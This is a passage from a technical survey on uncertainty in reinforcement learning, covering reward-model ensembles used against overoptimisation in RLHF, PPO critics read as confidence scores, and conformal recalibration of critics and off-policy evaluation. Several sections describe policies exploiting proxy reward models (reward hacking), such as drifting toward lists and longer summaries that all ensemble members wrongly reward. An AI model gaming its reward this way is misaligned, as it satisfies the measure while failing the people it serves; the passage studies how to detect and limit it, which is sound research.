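3. Five smaller proxy reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each, learn from the labels.
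4. A policy is optimised against the proxies, and the gold model scores its responses.

The last step uses either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxies score highest. The KL divergence from the original policy measures the amount of optimisation. For best-of-n it is taken as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for one response and 8.4 for 12,500, the largest number tested. As n grows, so do the divergence and the number of responses that could be chosen because the proxies overestimate them. Overoptimisation is evident when the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

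Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus λ times their variance. The third option resembles a lower confidence bound, but the multiple of the width that it subtracts grows with the width. At λ = 0.5, the penalty is half the width for a response with a width of 1 and twice the width for a response with a width of 4.

With best-of-n, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold score over a single proxy, by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. The mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, but the other two rules did not. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its performance.

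The proxies did disagree more after the shift. With noisy labels, their variance grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean, so the width grew about 1.6-fold. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. As with Soffair and Katz's penalty, less disagreement isn't evidence of smaller errors, because the policy may have moved towards responses on which the proxies make the same mistake.

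Coste and colleagues had a gold score for every response, so they could have compared the error in each reward estimate with its width. They would have needed to put the scores on a common scale first, because the labels record only which response was preferred, not by how much. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting reward gap between two responses is ln 3, or about 1.1, whether their gold scores differ by 0.1 or 10.

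Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. If τ is the weight of the KL penalty, the cautious score is

r̃ = −τ · log E[ exp(−r/τ) ],

where the average runs over the ensemble. A very large τ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores are Gaussian, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which fixes λ at 1/(2τ).

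For the KL weight of 0.01, λ would then be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in one of their PPO experiments. Hahami and colleagues allow the two kinds of caution to have separate weights, and suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for miscalibration. When the ensemble is small, a large λ can also give a result far below every member's score. If four reward models give a response 2 and the fifth gives it −3, the mean is 1 and the variance is 4. At τ = 0.1, the Gaussian version gives −19, while the exact formula gives −2.8. With five members, the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

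### Members that share their pre-training

The five proxy reward models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much sharing a pre-trained model matters. They pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task. From the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they built ensembles of five that either shared one pre-trained model or each used five different ones.

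On held-out preferences the 25 models were almost equally accurate (71.4 ± 0.8% for the largest size on a summarisation task), but they differed under optimisation. When one model picked the best of several responses, models that shared its pre-training scored the picked responses higher than models from other pre-trainings did. An ensemble with shared pre-training would therefore disagree too little on the responses that optimisation selects.

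When the largest reward models were used for best-of-n selection on summaries, the response chosen by a single reward model beat one from the unoptimised policy in 85.3% of cases. Choosing by the mean score of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when the members shared pre-training and 90% when they had different pre-trainings. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the minimum made little difference, and the mean usually did about as well as any other rule. The gain came mainly from averaging more varied models, not from the width.

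Reward models with different pre-training still shared some errors. After the policy was trained for helpfulness, about half of its responses contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, while a policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves toward outputs on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and that dropout may miss such errors too.

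*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model of the wrong form can mislead the policy even with unlimited training data. For example, readers might prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, while every summary in the data is under 100 words. Reward models that are linear in length will all learn that longer is better. With more data like this, their scores for a 200-word summary will converge, so the confidence width will shrink even though the scores are still wrong.

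Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, relate shared errors to the amount of search. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

v = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ),

and, for Gaussian errors and leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt, the best of K responses is overrated by at most √(2v · log K) on average. Take five judges with σ = 1 and 100 responses. If ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the limit rises from 1.36 to 2.35, while the expected variance between the judges falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A penalty based on disagreement would get smaller as the danger increased.

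### What a gold model can establish

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's scores are the truth by construction, because the gold model produced the labels. It can score any number of responses at any stage of optimisation, without sampling noise. The experiments can therefore show that a proxy is being exploited and that one rule resists this better than another. If the proxy and gold scores were on a common scale, the experiments could also measure coverage.

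An experiment that uses a gold model to score responses can't show that people would agree with those scores. An optimised policy writes responses that may be unusual for the gold model as well as the proxy, and a response that both models wrongly score highly counts as a success. The proxies may also be easier to train than models of real preferences, because their labels come from a similar network.

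Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences for two of their three tasks, so the larger reward model they used as a judge was not ground truth in the same sense. It was trained on the same data as the smaller ones and might share their errors. They therefore added a second judge, a general language model that had not seen those data, and found more overoptimisation with it. This fits their more negative conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

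An imperfect judge can also make an ensemble look worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share. If five models have independent errors with variance 1, the error of their mean has variance 0.2. If the judge's noise also has variance 1, the variance of the mean's error appears to be 1.2, and the models' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5. The noise doesn't change how much the models disagree with one another. If the judge shares the models' errors, the shared errors cancel and the ensemble looks better than it is.

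The remedy is to use two judges whose errors are independent. Subtracting each judge's scores from the ensemble's and taking the covariance between the two sets of differences removes the judges' noise. The judges should be of different kinds, such as an exact answer checker and a separate language model, because two similar language models would probably make correlated errors.

### Later tests of reward-model uncertainty

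*RewardUQ* provides a common set of tests for several kinds of width. It turns the intervals for two responses' scores into an interval for the probability that people prefer the first response. It then sorts the lower bounds into bins and compares each bin's average with how often people preferred the first response. If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.70 and people preferred the first response in 65% of cases, the bin's error is 0.05. Any average below 0.65 would give no error, however low it was, so *RewardUQ* combines this measure with one that favours confident, correct predictions.

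This is closer to measuring coverage than a rank correlation is, but averaging within a bin can hide bounds that fail for individual pairs. If the true probability is 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.4 for the rest, a lower bound of 0.6 holds for the bin's average of 0.65 but is wrong for half of the pairs. In the experiments, the model's size and initialization mattered most, and *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. That may improve the scores on recorded preferences, but all the ensemble members then start with the same errors.

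Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, predict quantiles of the reward and adjust the resulting intervals on held-out data. They compare this method, UARM, with dropout, ensembles and other methods by the mean squared error on the half of the test cases with the smallest widths:

| Dataset | Random half | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | UARM |
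| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

All the widths helped identify the more reliable scores. The methods also make different predictions, so part of UARM's lead may come from better predictions rather than better widths. The intervals have a nominal level of 90%, but the table doesn't show their actual coverage. The test cases come from the original datasets, not from an optimised policy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during optimisation may make the intervals less reliable.

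The proposed use of the widths would depend on their scale. The policy would learn from a group of responses to the same prompt, and the method would subtract the estimated noise variance from the variance of their scores. But the formula divides the full width of the interval by 1.645, when for Gaussian errors it should divide half the width, so it overstates the noise variance fourfold. If the scores in a group have a variance of 4, of which 1 is noise, the method subtracts 4 instead of 1. It then treats all the differences between the responses as noise, and the policy learns almost nothing from them.

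Other recent work tests the policy's choices. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward in best-of-n sampling. It trains the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tests it on harder mathematics and general reasoning. The inputs therefore shift, but the paper compares ways of selecting an answer and doesn't test whether the lower bound holds. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that more cautious training on fixed data can make later reward hacking worse. It uses the same three reward models for both the reward and the uncertainty signal, so an error shared by the models could affect both.

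None of these comparisons measures how often a reward model's interval contains the true score on responses from an optimised policy, although the gold-model design has made this possible since 2023.

### Reading a PPO critic as a confidence score

A token-level critic can itself supply a measure of confidence if the reward depends on how accurate an answer is. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, use this idea for questions with a numerical answer. Their method, CARE-PPO (not related to CARE-VI in design), trains the language model with PPO and gives it a reward that falls as the error ξ of its answer grows. The reward is either −ξ or

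8 · exp( −ξ² / (2 · 10²) ).

The critic learns to predict this reward, so a high prediction indicates a small expected error. Dividing the second version by 8 gives a confidence between 0 and 1. An error of 7.5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.75, and an error of 30 to 0.01. The critic's prediction thus serves as a width for the language model's answer, but the critic provides no width for the prediction itself.

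The critic's training target is the final reward, without discounting or bootstrapping from the critic's own later predictions. This makes the task much closer to ordinary regression.

Dhaliwal and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on estimating the carbohydrates in a described meal and predicting the price of a household appliance from its description. They evaluated the confidence estimates using the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), a ranking score like the one Badkul and Xie used for drug molecules. AUSE is zero for a perfect ordering.

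The critic had a lower AUSE than token probabilities, entropy and the model's stated confidence, on both tasks and with both model sizes. Even a critic trained on a simple right-or-wrong reward did better than these alternatives. Part of the advantage may come from checkpoint selection, since Dhaliwal and colleagues chose the critic by its AUSE on validation data.

They also tested shifted inputs, with meals described in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic as well as English, and electronics instead of appliances. The table gives the average error with the bounded reward.

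| Model | Meals, original test | Meals, shifted | Prices, appliances | Prices, electronics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | 11.50 g | 24.00 g | $14.37 | $19.17 |
| 8 billion parameters | 10.42 g | 24.26 g | $13.57 | $15.79 |

The critic still ranked the answers better than the alternatives did, which is good evidence that its ranking survives a moderate shift. But the errors on meals more than doubled, and because the AUSE depends only on the order of the confidences, it would not have revealed whether the critic's confidence fell accordingly. Dhaliwal and colleagues show that the distribution of the critic's outputs came to resemble that of the rewards during training, but they show this only on validation data of the original kind. Comparing average confidence with average reward on the shifted meals would be a simple test of the confidences' scale.

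These results are compatible with the near-chance rankings in *VinePPO* because the two tests measure different things. Suppose a language model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 20% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.9 throughout the first and 0.2 throughout the second ranks the problems perfectly, and a user could rely on it to decide which answers to check. But because its prediction never changes within a problem, it can't distinguish between two possible next steps, which is what PPO needs it to do.

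## Recalibrating widths with held-out data

A critic's widths can rank its errors well and still be too wide or too narrow overall. The standard way to correct their scale is split conformal prediction, which sets the width multiplier from errors measured on held-out cases with known answers instead of tuning it to maximize return.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose an ensemble has finished training, and we have 19 held-out state-action pairs with known true values. To get 90% coverage:

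1. Divide the critic's absolute error on each pair by its width. A ratio of 3 means that the error was three times the width.
2. Sort the 19 ratios from smallest to largest.
3. Compute 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18 and take the 18th ratio. Suppose it is 5.
4. Use β = 5 for every new prediction.

The five critics from the first section predicted a value of 10, with a width of 0.63, for an action whose true value is 7. With β = 5, their interval runs from 6.8 to 13.2, so it contains the true value.

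The procedure works because, if a new pair comes from the same source as the other 19, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, and the interval covers the true value in 18 of them. For n held-out cases and a target of 1 − α, the procedure uses the ratio at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that the coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if no two ratios are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine held-out cases, the position for 90% is beyond the end of the list, so the interval is infinite.

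The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The guarantee holds however bad the critic is, but β is large when the critic is very bad.

The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets and new cases. With 19 held-out pairs, the coverage of a particular β varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points; with 999 pairs, this falls to about 1 point. Coverage can also be good overall but poor in rare states. Rescaling can't help where all the critics agree on a wrong value, because multiplying a width of zero still gives zero.

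### Why a critic is hard to calibrate

Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured values in a simulator for 120 test states, which would have been enough to set a multiplier. For 90% coverage, the multiplier would be the 109th smallest ratio. It would apply only to states chosen in the same way, under the same frozen policy.

Outside a simulator, each case has at most one observed return, which comes from the policy that collected the data. Calibrating against single returns also produces an interval for the return rather than for its expected value. For the coin-flip action, even a perfect critic's interval would have to span 0 to 14.

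A tempting substitute is the temporal-difference residual, the gap between the critic's prediction and its bootstrapped target, because every stored transition provides one. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how weakly this gap relates to the value error. Write Δ for the critic's prediction minus the true value. Averaged over the randomness in the next step, the residual is

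Δ(s, a) − γ · E[ Δ(s′, a′) ].

If a critic overestimates every value by b, the residual is b − γb = (1 − γ)b. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 leaves a residual of 1. Errors that are randomly +1 or −1 also leave residuals with an average size of about 1. Calibrating on residuals would therefore give these two critics about the same scale, although one is wrong by 100 and the other by 1.

Missing data can hide the critic's error completely. Suppose the data contain only one transition, from a first state to a second, with no reward, and the true value of both states is 0. If γ is 0.9 and the critic predicts 9 for the first state and 10 for the second, the residual is zero even though the error in the first state is 9. Holding out more transitions of the same kind would not reveal this error.

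Fujimoto and colleagues also measured both residuals and value errors. They collected data with noisier versions of expert policies for five simulated robots, then trained critics either by minimising the residual directly or by fitted Q-evaluation. On the noisiest humanoid data, direct minimisation gave a mean squared residual of 0.07 but a value error of 63% of the average true value, while fitted Q-evaluation gave a mean squared residual of 484 and a value error of 10%. Residuals did correlate strongly with value errors among critics trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data, but such a correlation can't be used to work out the factor that converts one into the other.

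Even a multiplier based on true values goes out of date when the policy changes, because the states, the chosen actions and the true values all change with it. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses a related problem, feedback covariate shift, in which the distribution of new cases depends on the data already seen. The usual correction for shift assumes that this distribution is fixed in advance.

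### UNIQ

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses conformal calibration to decide how cautious an offline agent should be in each state. The method, also called UNIQ, builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns the value of a state from the actions in the dataset. IQL's loss has a level τ. At τ = 0.5 the state's value is the average over those actions, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. UNIQ lowers τ in states where its networks disagree:

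1. Set aside 20% of the transitions.
2. Train three value networks at each of three fixed levels. The width σ(s) is the standard deviation of the three predictions at the middle level, 0.7.
3. Every 5,000 steps, compute |r + γV̄(s′) − V̄(s)| for each held-out transition, where V̄ is the mean of those three networks, and take the 90% quantile q̂ of the results.
4. Divide the width by this quantile: u(s) = σ(s)/q̂.
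5. Set τ(s) by a smooth curve that falls from at most 0.90 or 0.95, depending on the task, towards 0.5 as u grows.

The held-out score is a residual, so a uniform error in the value networks would barely affect it. The conformal guarantee is that a new transition's residual will be below q̂ about 90% of the time, which does not bound the value error. Upadhyay states that the step is a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. An appendix contains the stronger claim that σ exceeds q̂ in at most 10% of familiar states, but the only supporting argument is that both quantities tend to be small where data are plentiful.

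The rescaling also has the opposite effect to split conformal prediction, where larger held-out errors widen every interval. UNIQ divides by the quantile q̂, so larger held-out errors make the agent less cautious. For example, with σ at 2 and an upper limit of 0.90 on τ, doubling the residuals raises q̂ from 2 to 4 and τ from 0.70 to 0.87. Early in training, when the networks fit worst, q̂ is large and τ is close to its most optimistic level in most states. Upadhyay describes the mechanism as essentially inactive then.

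UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three runs on nine datasets from three simulated robots, and it beat IQL's published scores, which average 81.6, on all nine. EDAC (92.9) and ReBRAC (89.7) averaged higher than UNIQ, but Upadhyay presents UNIQ as a method that saves memory, not as the highest scorer.

UNIQ also subtracts κσ(s′) from the value in the critic's training target, where κ is a width multiplier. This penalty uses the raw width σ instead of the rescaled u, so the conformal step can't make κ transferable between tasks. Upadhyay tested four values of κ, with one run per setting:

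| κ | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

A multiplier of 1 was acceptable on the walker and the best setting on the hopper's medium data, but the agent performed very badly with it on the hopper's replay data. SAC-N's best multipliers differed in the same direction between the two hopper datasets. For the main results, Upadhyay chose κ separately for each task, using 0 for two datasets and 0.5 for the other seven.

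I don't think the experiments show that the conformal step helps. Upadhyay points out that removing it lowered the score on the hopper's replay data from 59.3 to 16.1, but the 59.3 came from κ = 0 and the 16.1 from κ = 1. At κ = 1, the version with the step scored 13.7. A version with one network per level, which makes the width zero everywhere, averaged 59.1 over the four tasks, compared with 59.4 for the full method. Even the 59.4 is doubtful, because it supposedly uses κ = 0.5 on three of the tasks, but the scores listed for them are identical to the sweep's scores for κ = 1. With the sweep's scores for κ = 0.5, the average would be about 57.5, no better than the 57.7 for κ = 0 on every task.

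### Weighting for a known shift

If the new cases come from a different distribution, weighted conformal prediction weights each held-out case x by ω(x), its density among the new cases divided by its density among the old. The procedure sorts the held-out scores as before, then adds up their weights until they reach 90% of the total. The total includes the new case's own weight, which the method places at a score of infinity because that case's error is unknown.

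Tibshirani and colleagues tested conformal intervals under a shift in the data, using 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections and averaging over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of cases without a shift, but 82.2% when the test data were resampled to differ from the held-out data. Weighting by the true density ratio raised this to 90.8%, but coverage then varied more from split to split because a few cases received most of the weight.

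The theorem assumes, instead of exchangeability, that the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed and that ω is known up to a constant factor. The new distribution also can't include inputs that were impossible under the old one. For a critic, these conditions could hold if the policy and the environment stay fixed and only the mix of starting states changes. If the policy changes, the true values in the held-out data are out of date, and weighting the inputs doesn't update them.

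Where similar cases are rare, the interval becomes infinite. Suppose the 99 held-out pairs have a total weight of 99 and a new pair has a weight of 20. Then 20/119, or 17%, of the weight lies at infinity, which leaves less than the required 90% on finite scores. This is why the weighted method in the benchmark of Lawal and colleagues abstained so often under hard shift. Abstention is useful if the agent can fall back on, say, a conventional controller or a human expert. But estimated weights may fail to flag an unfamiliar case, because the held-out data provide little information about densities in regions they don't contain.

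### Allowing for an unknown shift

One can also assume a limit on how far the new distribution may be from the old and widen the intervals to match. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does this for a safety monitor. The monitor predicts a system's path with an interval around it, checks whether the worst path inside the interval would break a formal rule, and overrides the controller if it would.

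Intervals must be wider to guarantee coverage when the new cases may come from a different distribution than the held-out data. The total-variation distance measures this difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.05, an interval calibrated for 95% still covers at least 90% of the new cases. If it may be 0.10, no finite interval can guarantee 90%, because a tenth of the new cases could be unlike anything in the held-out data and have errors of any size. The guarantee assumes a limit on the distance instead of exchangeability, and nobody can check that limit from the held-out data alone.

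*C-GRPO* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a conformal method used in training language models. It calibrates on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and tests on increasingly different questions. With a target of 88%, coverage stayed above the lower bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This is a weak test when the shift is large, because the bound would be only 38% at a distance of 0.5.

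### Intervals for the return of a new policy

Several methods apply conformal prediction to off-policy evaluation. Their intervals are for the return of a single episode, whereas the bootstrap intervals described earlier are for the policy's average value. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) argues for single-episode intervals because individual outcomes can vary widely around the average, and this variation matters to someone such as a patient choosing a treatment.

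*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies importance sampling to whole trajectories, so its weights become extremely uneven over long episodes. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, reduce this problem by using short segments:

1. Train a distributional critic for the new policy on part of the data.
2. For each held-out segment of k steps, add up the k observed rewards, with discounting, and complete the return with a random draw from the critic's predicted distribution at the last state.
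3. Sample segments at random, favouring those that the new policy would be more likely to produce.
4. Take a high quantile of the gaps between these completed returns and the critic's average prediction, and use it as the half-width of the interval.
5. Repeat with new samples and combine the intervals.

The table gives results for a two-state problem with a 90% target, 400 trajectories of 30 steps and γ = 0.8. In the off-policy case, the new policy switched states with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.4 and 0.8 in the data.

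| Observed steps k | Coverage, same policy | Coverage, new policy | Interval length, new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 8.13 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 8.47 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 8.90 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 9.26 |

These figures measure coverage on a sequential problem, which few of the studies of critics report. Without calibration, the critic's own quantiles covered less than 90%. The method also came close to 90% on Mountain Car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill.

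The test is easy, though, because the policy changes only slightly and, with only two states, none are unfamiliar. Gan and colleagues also used long simulated trajectories to tune how the intervals are combined, which wouldn't be possible with recorded data alone. With k = 2 and the new policy, coverage ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 depending on how the intervals were combined.

A longer discount horizon would make the calibration harder, because the completed return contains the critic's own prediction. If the critic overestimates every return by b, the completed return is on average γᵏb too high, so the average gap between the prediction and the completed return is only (1 − γᵏ)b. With k = 3 observed steps, that is 49% of the error at γ = 0.8 but 3% at γ = 0.99. Reaching 49% at γ = 0.99 would take 67 observed steps, and the weights would again be products of many ratios.

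The paper's theorem accounts for both difficulties. In the limit of a large held-out set, coverage is at least 90% minus a term for errors in the weights and another for errors in the critic's predicted distribution. The second term can be large. For example, suppose returns are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.5 and the predicted distribution is off by 0.5 on average in its worst state. At γ = 0.8, this term lowers the guaranteed coverage by 36 percentage points with k = 1 and 16 with k = 8, far more than the shortfall in the experiments.

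The theorem also requires the old policy to take every action with probability above some fixed positive bound. The method does not detect when this overlap is missing, so, as with the statistical bootstrap, the interval may be narrow and wrong if the new policy takes an action that never appears in the data. Weighted conformal prediction, by contrast, has a weight at infinity that can trigger an abstention.

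### Recalibrating online

An agent that keeps acting can correct its multiplier as errors come in. Gibbs and Candès introduced a method of this kind in 2021, and Upadhyay suggests adding it to UNIQ. Applied to the width multiplier β with a 90% coverage target and step size η, the rule raises β by 0.9η after every miss and lowers it by 0.1η after every hit. The increases and decreases balance when one interval in ten misses.

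Adding up the changes over T predictions gives the miss rate exactly:

miss rate = 0.1 + (β_T − β₀)/(ηT).

If η is 0.1 and β rises from 2 to 5 over 1,000 predictions, 13% of the intervals have missed the true answer. As long as β stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks over time, however the distribution changes. The method therefore does not assume exchangeability, but it needs to receive the true answer after each prediction.

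A critic rarely gets such answers. The return arrives only at the end of the episode, when the policy may have changed, and it is a single noisy sample of the value. An offline critic gets no feedback on the actions its new policy chooses. The rule would work again if a residual replaced the answer, but it would then control how often the residual exceeds its limit, as in UNIQ.

When the agent reaches a state unlike any it has seen before, the multiplier β keeps its old value and grows only after the interval has missed. That may be acceptable for a simulated robot that can fall over and try again, but it is much less useful for a treatment decision, where the first miss can harm the patient.
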